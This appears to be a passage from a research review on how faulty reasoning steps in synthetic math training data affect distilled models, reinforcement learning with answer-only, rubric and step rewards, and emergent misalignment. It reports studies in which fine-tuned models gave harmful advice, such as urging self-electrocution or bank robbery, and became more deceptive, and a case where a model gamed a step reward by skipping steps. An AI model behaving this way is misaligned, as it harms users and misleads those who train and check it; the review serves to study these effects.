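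Jiang and colleagues report that the teacher's steps again contained more errors than the untrained student's in a test on 500 MATH questions, but they give no error rates.

They treat mathematics as a boundary case because it lacks the main conditions of the medical result. Copying couldn't explain the increase in errors in the medical case, where the teacher's steps had a lower error rate than the student's, but it may explain some of the increase in math, where the teacher's error rate was higher. Accuracy on GSM8K also hardly changed, so there was no gain in answers to contrast with the steps. A numerical answer is also better evidence of the calculation behind it than a multiple-choice letter is of the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

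Copying may still not be the whole explanation, since the trained student's error rate was also higher than the teacher's. But if all undecided steps were correct, the student's rate would be 9.8 percent and the teacher's 8.8 percent, too close to support a firm conclusion.

### Shuffled rationales

If training on rationales helps only because the student learns the reasoning, nonsensical rationales should not help. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by shuffling the words in each training rationale. These are their results on commonsense questions with five options:

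| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

Shuffling the rationales did little harm when they came after the answer. In that order, the student answers before it writes any reasoning, so the rationale can affect accuracy only through training. A few important words from the rationale worked about as well as the full text, which suggests that the student mainly learned which ideas go with which answer.

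When the shuffled rationale came before the answer, accuracy fell sharply, in one case to the level of random guessing. Math datasets normally use this order, so we can learn little about them from the case where shuffling did no harm. The student models were also small and older, and the questions involved no mathematics.

Shuffling whole steps does less damage than shuffling words. In the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, it only cancelled the gain in accuracy, but it made the student's reasoning incoherent. Over 92 percent of the student's responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider, and the student referred to calculations it had never made. The researchers shuffled only the exploratory part of each training text and left the explanation of the solution at the end intact, which may have helped preserve the student's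 accuracy.

### Rationales from a different problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each problem with a rationale from a different one. The task was to find a path through a maze. The researchers solved 500,000 mazes with A*, a standard search algorithm, and used its log of the cells it considered as the rationale. A program could then check every step of the logs that trained models wrote. In a second dataset, the researchers swapped the logs between mazes but kept each maze's correct path.

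| Training text | Solved, mazes without loops | Solved, mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct log, then path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Log from another maze, then path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Each column shows models trained and tested on the same kind of maze. None of the models trained on exchanged logs wrote a valid log, yet they solved at least as many mazes as the models trained on correct ones. Even models trained on correct logs sometimes reached the goal after writing an invalid log, in 2 percent of the solved mazes without loops and 19 percent of those with random walls.

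When correct and exchanged logs were mixed in a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy first fell as the share of exchanged logs grew, then recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in training text. If this also holds in mathematics, a dataset with some faulty rationales could reduce accuracy more than its error rate suggests. But a faulty rationale, unlike an exchanged log, is usually still mostly relevant to its problem.

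The main experiment used a model of about 380 million parameters that had never seen ordinary text. When the team fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-8B instead, irrelevant logs no longer had an advantage:

| Training text for Qwen3-8B | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct log, then path | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Log from another maze, then path | 98.0% | 76.6% |

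Training on paths alone was enough for the familiar mazes. On mazes with long corridors, correct logs raised accuracy by 21 points, while irrelevant logs slightly lowered it. So the content of a rationale can matter a great deal for a pretrained student model.

A student model can also learn to write a false rationale in ordinary language before a correct answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on questions about short texts, pairing correct answers with deliberately wrong reasoning. One question was where a man worked while he was also employed by Haigazian University. A Llama student wrote that the relevant fact was his work for a Royal Air Force college in 1959, which was several years too early. It then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia", which visibly contradicts its reasoning.

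These results don't mean that models generally ignore what they write in mathematics. In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 open models math problems with rationales written by OpenAI's o3, then blocked the models' access to the expressions that link each problem to its answer. This affected the final answers, so the answers depended on those expressions. However, an answer can depend on steps that are invalid.

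### Training the next model on a student's rationales

A developer may use a fine-tuned student as the teacher for another model. Jiang and colleagues consider this the most serious consequence of their findings, because checking the student's final answers would leave many of its false steps in the new training data. Both versions of the student answered 784 medical questions correctly, so their solutions to these questions would all pass such a check. In those solutions, false steps rose 28 percent after training, from 1,386 to 1,770, and correct steps fell 40 percent, from 4,879 to 2,950.

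No second student was trained, so its behavior can only be inferred. It would probably copy some of the false steps, since the SFT loss treats them like any other text. It might add fewer errors of its own if its knowledge were close to its teacher's, as the result with Qwen3-14B suggests. The error rate would not necessarily rise by another 20 points in each round and could level off.

The decline would probably be slower in mathematics, because an answer check removes more faulty rationales there and fine-tuning hardly changed the number of false steps per GSM8K solution. Rationales that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning would still pass the check in every round. The decline might barely show in accuracy, since student models can remain fairly accurate even after training on rationales with wrong answers.

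Direct evidence about repeatedly reusing model-written text is mostly anecdotal. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that developers call training on the output of an already distilled model "breathing second-hand smoke", because the new student may get stuck in loops while reasoning. In its own experiments, some students repeated sentences or derived the same result repeatedly. A student trained directly on the output of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never did. Neither did students trained on new rationales that one model wrote and another reviewed, so reusing model-written text doesn't always cause loops.

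There is firmer evidence that a teacher's habits can harm a student even when every answer is right. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that showing the teacher the answer before it wrote its rationales lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. Most of the damage came from rationales that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss. A small sample of rationales was enough to rank eight possible teachers by how much harm they would do, so developers can check for this habit before training.

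## Reinforcement learning on faulty rationales and after them

After SFT, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own rationales and training makes those with high rewards more likely. In mathematics, they often use an answer-only reward. This has the same weakness as an answer check, because a false-positive rationale gets the same reward as a sound one. But reinforcement learning can undo damage from SFT, because any error that changes the answer lowers the reward.

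### How GRPO compares rationales

DeepSeek trained its R1 model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a standard method. The model writes a group of rationales for the same problem, and software gives each one a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the advantage of rationale i as

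$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is the rationale's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rationales with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. All tokens in a rationale get the same advantage, whether or not they belong to a valid step.

Suppose the group consists of the four solutions to Lena's problem, in which 2 notebooks cost 2 dollars each and a pen costs 3:

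| Steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 + 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 × 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO reinforces the false-positive rationale as strongly as the sound one. Overall, it reinforces the false rule of adding the number of notebooks to the price more than the valid multiplication. The multiplication appears in the first and third rationales, whose advantages cancel out, while the false rule appears only in a rationale with an advantage of +1.

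If only one of the four answers is right, its rationale gets an advantage of 1.73. A false-positive rationale therefore gets the most reinforcement when no sound rationale reaches the right answer, which is most likely on hard problems. If all four answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal.

Other problems can correct the false rule. It usually gives a wrong answer when the numbers change, and a rationale that uses it then gets a negative advantage whenever another one in the group succeeds. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derive the general condition for an idealized model that chooses among known operations at each step. It depends on the ratio

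$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{the model chooses the step})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

On average, training reinforces the step if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. The step's validity matters only through its effect on the answer. If the valid steps have a clear advantage throughout, the model learns the correct sequence, and the number of updates this takes grows with the square of the sequence's length. But a weak model may make so many later mistakes that a valid step seldom leads to a right answer. Suppose it gets the right answer 30 percent of the time when it attempts a derivation and 60 percent of the time when it jumps to a remembered answer. Then ρ is 2 for the jump, and training favours it.

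### Accuracy after corrupted SFT data

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much errors in SFT data still matter after GRPO. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and GSM8K's grade-school math problems. To find realistic errors, they manually classified 601 wrong-answer rationales from a preliminary GRPO run, and 93.5 percent contained at least one of six types of error. They then wrote software that inserts one of these errors into a correct rationale and recalculates the steps after it.

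In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of these students have black hair, and six students have both. The correct rationale calculates 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes and 12 × 3/2 = 18 students in total. The software produced these versions:

| Error | Altered step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 15.626 |
| Invented number | 8 × 2 = 16 | 24 |
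| Wrong operator | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 | 72 |
| Wrong number from the text | 2 × 3/2 = 3 | 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 108 |
| Forgotten step | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 |

They placed the error in either the first or the last equation and corrupted between 10 and 100 percent of the rationales, in steps of 10. They also combined steps and answers in three ways:

- faulty steps with the wrong answer that follows from them
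- faulty steps with the right answer
- sound steps with a wrong answer

In the last two combinations, the answer contradicts the steps. Including one uncorrupted set, there were 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 + 1 = 361 training sets. After SFT on each set, the model continued with GRPO on the original problems, with eight rationales per group. The accuracies below are pass@2, the share of problems for which at least one of two attempts is right.

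| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K rationales | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| All rationales corrupted (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Eight correct format examples | – | 60.93% |
| Eight incorrect format examples | – | 69.30% |

After SFT alone, accuracy fell for all six error types as the share of corrupted rationales rose, though it fell more slowly for invented numbers than for the others. An error in the first equation was more harmful than one in the last, probably because more steps depended on it.

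Training on sound steps with a wrong answer lowered accuracy the most, followed by faulty steps with a wrong answer, and then faulty steps with the right answer. This order is plausible because the test grades only final answers, and a student model trained on sound steps with a wrong answer learns to end with a number that does not follow from its reasoning.

These differences almost vanished after GRPO. After SFT, the worst student scored 43.57 points below the one trained on uncorrupted data and got hardly any answers right. After GRPO, the largest gap was 1.83 points.

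Each format example has three lines and contains one sum. A correct one adds 26 and 760 to get 786, while an incorrect one gives 655 + 115 as 26. The model performed better after GRPO when SFT had used eight incorrect examples than when it had used thousands of correct GSM8K rationales. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of a rationale, while GRPO teaches the reasoning. They suspect that longer SFT on detailed solutions narrows the range of approaches the model tries during GRPO.

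Format probably also explains much of the low score without SFT. The grader accepts an answer only in an exact format, and the model's text was poorly formatted when GRPO started from the untuned model. Without SFT, the model solved 80.1 percent of problems when given 32 attempts at each, and SFT before GRPO added less than 10 points. It is harder to explain why eight incorrect examples led to a score 8 points higher than eight correct ones, since training on false sums should hardly work better than training on true ones. Chance may account for part of the gap.

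Accuracy after SFT did not predict accuracy after GRPO, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.00. But the students trained on GSM8K rationales all ended up near 60 percent accuracy, which left little variation to predict.

### Conditions that favoured the recovery

Misra and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to strictly filter SFT data for faulty steps if the reward in later reinforcement learning is reliable. They tested one small model on one easy dataset, where an error in the working usually changes the answer and so lowers the reward. On harder problems, false-positive rationales are more common, and GRPO would reinforce them.

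The reference answers were also clean. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of code, distinguishes two kinds of reward error. Random errors in up to 15 percent of rewards do little harm, because they average out over many attempts. A weak test, however, rewards the same wrong program every time. A wrong reference answer would have the same effect in mathematics. In the invented vote that made 12 the reference answer to the course problem, GRPO would give each of the seven faulty solutions an advantage of 1.13 and each of the five sound ones −0.88.

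Misra and colleagues did not check whether the models' reasoning steps were valid after GRPO. In ProcessBench, few GSM8K solutions with correct answers had a faulty step, so most of the recovered answers may rest on sound reasoning. But the models in ProcessBench had not recently been trained on corrupted rationales, let alone on faulty steps followed by correct answers.

### Whether an answer-only reward improves reasoning

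A dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning ability began in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts has the right answer. Models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. This suggested that the training only makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find.

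Wen and colleagues object that pass@k counts lucky answers. With 1,024 random guesses per problem, for example, a program would solve about 64 percent of the AIME problems. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the rationale is sound as well. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

Ordinary pass@K uses the number of right answers in place of D. The notebook group has two right answers, but only one of them has a sound rationale, so its pass@2 is 83 percent and its CoT-Pass@2 is 50 percent.

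They measured pass@K and CoT-Pass@K for Qwen2.5-32B and for a version trained with an answer-only reward. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each rationale several times. The original model caught up on pass@K, as usual, but the trained version stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems could not have been in the original model's training data because they appeared after it was trained. The benefit was less apparent on MATH-500 and another contest collection, and there was none on a test with many physics problems.

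Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the improvement. Let p be the share of sound rationales, α the chance that a sound one reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for a faulty one. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

GRPO therefore favours sound rationales on average if α is greater than β. For example, with p = 0.3, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the average advantage is +1.13 for sound rationales and −0.48 for faulty ones. But the 20% of faulty rationales that reach the right answer still get +1.13 each, and the rest get −0.89. A particular faulty method can become more common if it reaches the right answer more often than the group as a whole. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce right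 answers.

In their own training run, the share of correct answers that had sound rationales rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its rationales still had flaws.

Mang and colleagues argue against rewarding only the final answer, because this reinforces miracle steps along with real derivations. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions from the model in which they had found these steps. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model produced at least one solution with a correct answer and sound reasoning for only 26.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. Correct answers kept increasing with more attempts, but the share of problems with a verified solution levelled off at around 64 attempts.

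The two results are compatible, because Wen and colleagues compared a trained model with its original version, while Mang and colleagues looked at the faults that remained. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and remaining flaws while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right-answer rationales with a flaw stayed at around 30 percent. If accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent with that share unchanged, the number of sound solutions per 100 attempts would rise from 14 to 42, and the number of flawed solutions with right answers from 6 to 18. The model would reason soundly three times as often, but a right answer would be no better evidence of sound reasoning than before.

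The studies still have conflicting results on whether the share of faulty rationales falls during training. They used different models and different judges, whose standards may differ.

### Gains without the rationale

Accuracy can also rise without the model relying on its rationales. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle and math task, rewarding only its final answers. They cut its rationales off at successive points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. On 19 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the rationale during training, and on 18 the dependence was close to zero by the end.

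In a second test, another model read the rationale with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. If that model gave the same answer both times, the rationale counted as sufficient by itself. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. In matrix manipulation, for example, accuracy could improve while the rationale shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended low, training without any rationale improved the model about as much.

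A small amount of SFT on good rationales before reinforcement learning considerably raised both measures, which concern faithfulness and completeness rather than validity. Still, the gains suggest that good SFT data may have a benefit that would not show in the accuracies Misra and colleagues report. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds limits to what an answer-only reward changes. The reward altered the probabilities of a model's outputs but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

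### Rewards from a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer-only reward with a score for the whole argument. They built the scorer in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, a list of things that a sound solution must do by any method, such as justifying an assumption or proving a pattern beyond the first few cases.
2. Gemini scored solutions from several models against the rubrics, from 0 to 10.
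3. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict these scores.

The predicted score, divided by 10, then served as the reward. Suppose the four notebook rationales got scores of 10, 2, 8 and 1. Under GRPO, their advantages would be +1.24, −0.85, +0.72 and −1.11. The false rule would lose probability, and the valid steps with the misstated answer would gain some. (Mang and colleagues used PPO, a related algorithm, but the effect of the scores is similar.)

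After training with rubric rewards, the verified rate on AIME 2024 was 62.6 percent instead of 26.7. The model also reached more right answers on all four test sets. The faults in its solutions changed as follows:

| Fault | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

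Irrelevant errors probably increased because the solutions became longer and more detailed. The result is mixed for SFT data, since a student model would also learn those errors.

The scorer gave some false positives a 10, which earned them the full reward. They made up 17.6 percent of the solutions with that score, compared with 98.2 percent of those with a score of 0. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, scored the training examples and judged the final solutions. Its verdicts on those solutions agreed well with those of human experts and showed no preference for the rubric-trained model. But Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, so they cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's ability.

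### Learning from the steps of wrong-answer rationales

Giving credit to single steps, including those in rationales that reach wrong answers, is an older idea. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) developed it for synthetic math data in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, after noticing a problem with rationales that reach right answers.

Two teacher models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these, then wrote 100 solutions to each problem. A new training set included up to four of the student's solutions per problem, all of which reached the right answer. Training on this set worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning on twice as many of the teachers' problems. But adding more solutions that reached the right answer to the same problems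 eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made the student worse.

Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps, which are incorrect or irrelevant steps in a solution that still reaches the right answer. When a valid step follows a spurious one in the training text, SFT teaches the student to associate the two, and the spurious step may lead it to a wrong answer on another problem. To test this, they took steps after which the student usually reached a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions with right answers. After training on these solutions, the student did worse than the model that had written them and often produced more such steps.

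To find out which steps help, they estimate a value Q for each one, the chance that a continuation from that point reaches the right answer. The advantage of step i is the change in this chance:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Suppose a student succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts at a problem. In one rationale that ends in a wrong answer, its chance of success is 70 percent after the first step and 0 after the second and third. Each step's advantage is the change in that chance, so the first step has an advantage of +0.1, the second −0.7 and the third 0. An answer check would discard the whole rationale, but these values show that the second step caused the failure.

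Setlur and colleagues cut off each wrong-answer rationale after the first step with the lowest Q, here the second, and paired it with a right-answer solution. They then trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in a pair relative to the rejected one. They proved that an ideal version of this method is equivalent to reinforcement learning that gives more weight to steps with a higher advantage. Training on pairs of complete right-answer and wrong-answer solutions did not improve on SFT. It also teaches the student to avoid valid steps in wrong-answer solutions and prefer faulty steps in right-answer ones.

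Students trained with the step-level pairs did about as well as others that had only SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems, which is the "eight-fold" efficiency in the paper's full title. The method does not give an eightfold saving in computing, because it needs many extra continuations to estimate Q. The gain in accuracy is also smaller than the figure may suggest, because the error rate fell slowly with the number of problems D, roughly as D<sup>−0.15</sup> on GSM8K and D<sup>−0.05</sup> on MATH. At these rates, eight times as many problems reduce the error rate by about 27 percent of its value on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH (for example, from 50 to 45 percent).

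The estimate of Q has the same weakness as the Monte Carlo labels for PRMs, so the false step in the notebook problem would have a high Q.

### Penalties and rewards for steps since 2024

Later methods evaluate the steps more directly. Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find flaws in rationales that reach the right answer, and used it to adjust the reward. A rationale with the right answer gets 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is flawed, while any rationale with a wrong answer gets −1.

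The advantage a flawed rationale receives depends on the rest of its group. In the notebook example, the false-positive rationale would still have a small positive advantage of 0.30, compared with 1.51 for the sound one. If the other three rationales were all sound, it would get −1.73. Training can therefore reinforce a flawed solution as a first step towards the right answer, then discourage it once the model can do better. Ding, Zhang and colleagues observed a need for this first step when they penalized flawed rationales as heavily as wrong answers from the start. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up well ahead of one trained with an answer-only reward.

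Their adjusted reward raised accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA-Diamond, and lowered the share of flawed rationales without making the text longer. It increased training time by less than 20 percent. Another of their rewards was the proportion of steps before the first error. With this reward, the model learned to write only steps in which it had very high confidence and skip the rest, which produced more of the unexplained jumps that the reward was meant to prevent.

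*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares step rewards and answer rewards in small models. Rewarding only steps raised CoT-Pass@1 to 0.64, from 0.33 in the untrained model, but made the rationales wordy. A mix of 90 percent step reward and 10 percent answer reward scored highest on logical validity (0.60). Rewarding only answers produced shorter rationales whose steps matched the reference solutions less often.

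### Formal checks during reinforcement learning

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the model call a formal solver while it writes. After each step in ordinary language, the model writes a formal version, runs it and receives the result before continuing. In one example, Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. A model writes that Diana therefore scores higher than Bob, which the solver can refute with a counterexample, such as 10 points for Alice, 9 for Bob, 2 for Diana and 1 for Charlie.

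Cao and colleagues applied formal checks to ordinary rationales, and the solver disproved 39.3 percent of the steps in rationales with right answers and 52.4 percent in those with wrong answers. Both rates are far above the 2.9 percent of steps that the judges in *Reasoning Jury* flagged. Weaker models may explain some of the difference, and faulty translations into formal language may explain more.

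Although the method aims to penalize faulty steps, its reward has no term for a disproved step. It scores the format, the use of the solver and the final answer. A false-positive rationale can therefore still earn as much as a sound one, unless the solver's feedback leads the model to correct it. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
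|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 6.5% | 30.0% |
| SFT in ordinary language | 56.6% | 8.5% | 36.3% |
| The same, then GRPO | 54.4% | 4.8% | 37.0% |
| SFT with formal checks | 77.2% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| The same, then GRPO | 78.6% | 20.8% | 51.9% |
| GRPO with formal checks, no SFT | 71.0% | 10.2% | 42.7% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT on rationales with formal checks, and GRPO added 2.1 points to the average. As in the experiments by Misra and colleagues, GRPO worked better after SFT than without it. Here, however, the content of the SFT data made a large difference, and the model trained in ordinary language was still 15 points behind on average after GRPO.

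Part of that gap may come from calculation rather than logic, because the models with formal checks could also run code. Cao and colleagues first required a formal check of every part of the argument. The model then used the solver to confirm sums instead of computing them, which hurt its math scores. The scores rose substantially once the model could calculate directly and use the solver only for logical steps that needed checking.

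## Behaviour outside mathematics after training on wrong solutions

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers can change how it behaves on questions outside the training subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with security holes, and the model began to give harmful answers to everyday questions. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the subject of narrow training on bad outputs is called emergent misalignment.

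Training on wrong math solutions can also change how a model behaves outside mathematics. The clearest cases come from solutions that researchers made wrong on purpose, whereas errors in synthetic math data are mostly accidental and surrounded by correct steps.

### Deliberately wrong answers in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the effect of training on wrong answers in subjects other than code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including math, health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and then gave it 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for ten ideas for making money quickly. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested robbing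 a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

A response counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment, while training on wrong answers caused a similar degree of it in all eight subjects, including math. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, perhaps partly because training on obvious errors produced more absurd responses, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

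In the published math example, the question is how to use Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a function under a constraint. The obviously wrong answer describes the method as a way of fitting statistical models that needs no constraints. The subtly wrong answer sets up the right kind of equation but states that the constraint need not be imposed separately. This fails, for example, when maximizing xy subject to x + y = 10. Setting the derivatives of xy + λ(x + y) with respect to x and y to zero gives only x = y = −λ, which holds for any λ. The constraint is needed to get x = y = 5.

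This question asks for an explanation and has no single final answer to check, so the math set may resemble bad tutoring more than a collection of rationales.

To find out why the effect spreads, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on wrong answers strengthens a malicious character, including its other behaviour, because such a character is more likely to give wrong answers. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only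 in the subject it was trained on, but general misbehaviour is more stable and more efficient to learn.

### Math solutions at five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on math rationales, reported in *Knowingly Wrong*. They had a model solve GSM8K's grade-school problems with one deliberate mistake, then rewrite each solution three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated all the versions, and the team sorted them into five levels.

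In one problem, the maximum reward in a game called CoinRun is half of another game's maximum of 240, and a program gets 90 percent of it. The correct answer is 108. A smaller Qwen model wrote these solutions:

| Level | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 / 2 = 120, then 120 × 0.90 | 110 |
| 3 | CoinRun's maximum is 360, so 360 × 0.9 = 324 | 324 |
| 5 | The program got 10 percent of a maximum of 480, so 480 × 0.5 = 240 | 240 |

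The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level of error and tested it on unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers was 4 percent after training on the mildest math errors and over 60 percent after training on the worst, which caused little loss of general ability.

The level-1 solution looks most like an ordinary slip in synthetic data, and 4 percent is a small effect. In *Position* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences, such as tastes in art, led to similar rates of 4.5 and 5.9 percent. Domingues and colleagues point out that rates depend on the test questions, the judge and the cut-off for a misaligned answer, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Mild errors may also do damage that this rate does not measure. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, already lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests at level 1, though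 fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to a conflict between what the model writes and what it still believes. After training, the model wrote wrong solutions to new problems, but on multiple-choice questions it still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. The less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The same pattern held for trivia, cooking and sports rules.

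In this experiment, the more wrong a claim was, the less the model believed it, so the results can't show whether wrongness or disbelief matters. A second experiment kept the false claim the same and changed how the model learned it. For each of 12 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, one dataset came from a model instructed to assert a falsehood and another from a model given a coherent story in which that falsehood was true. Training on the story-based dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts and left the model with a weaker belief in the truth.

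If this explanation is right, an error that the student model does not detect should do less harm outside mathematics. A 27-billion-parameter model can easily solve most GSM8K problems, so a wrong solution probably conflicts with the answer it would give. On a hard competition problem, it may not strongly favor any answer. The study did not test such problems, or models that reason at length before they answer.

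All the wrong solutions in the study ended in a wrong number, so an answer check would have removed them all. The results are therefore most relevant to datasets without an answer filter, and they do not directly show the effects of training on false-positive rationales.

### Honesty after training on wrong math

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested for dishonesty rather than malice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong math solutions. One of their tests, DeceptionBench, compares a model's beliefs with its reasoning and final response in situations that encourage deception.

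| Math training data | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Correct | 24.0% |
| Subtly wrong | 24.3% |
| Severely wrong | 31.1% |

Subtly wrong solutions thus had almost no effect compared with correct ones. Results were mixed on another test, MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. When the model had to provide facts, its honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct math and 34.3 after training on wrong math. When it was prompted to spread disinformation, its score was higher after training on wrong math.

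### Errors that nobody planted

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,039 low-quality answers that people wrote to math questions. These answers contain natural mistakes, so they resemble accidental errors more closely than the synthetic answers do. The fine-tuned model gave some misaligned responses, but mainly when it had also become incoherent. Once the team excluded versions of the model that gave too many garbled or off-topic responses, fewer than 1 percent of the remaining responses were misaligned.

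Several other observations suggest that the mistakes were not the main cause of these responses. Across the human-written datasets, training on flawed data led to only slightly more misalignment than training on good data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active after training on any of these datasets. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of them, training on the reworded versions caused less incoherence and misalignment, so unfamiliar wording may have contributed.

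The exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave misaligned responses 7 percent of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human-written data raised this to as much as three times that rate. Harmless data also raised it, and the misaligned responses were mostly of the same kinds as before.

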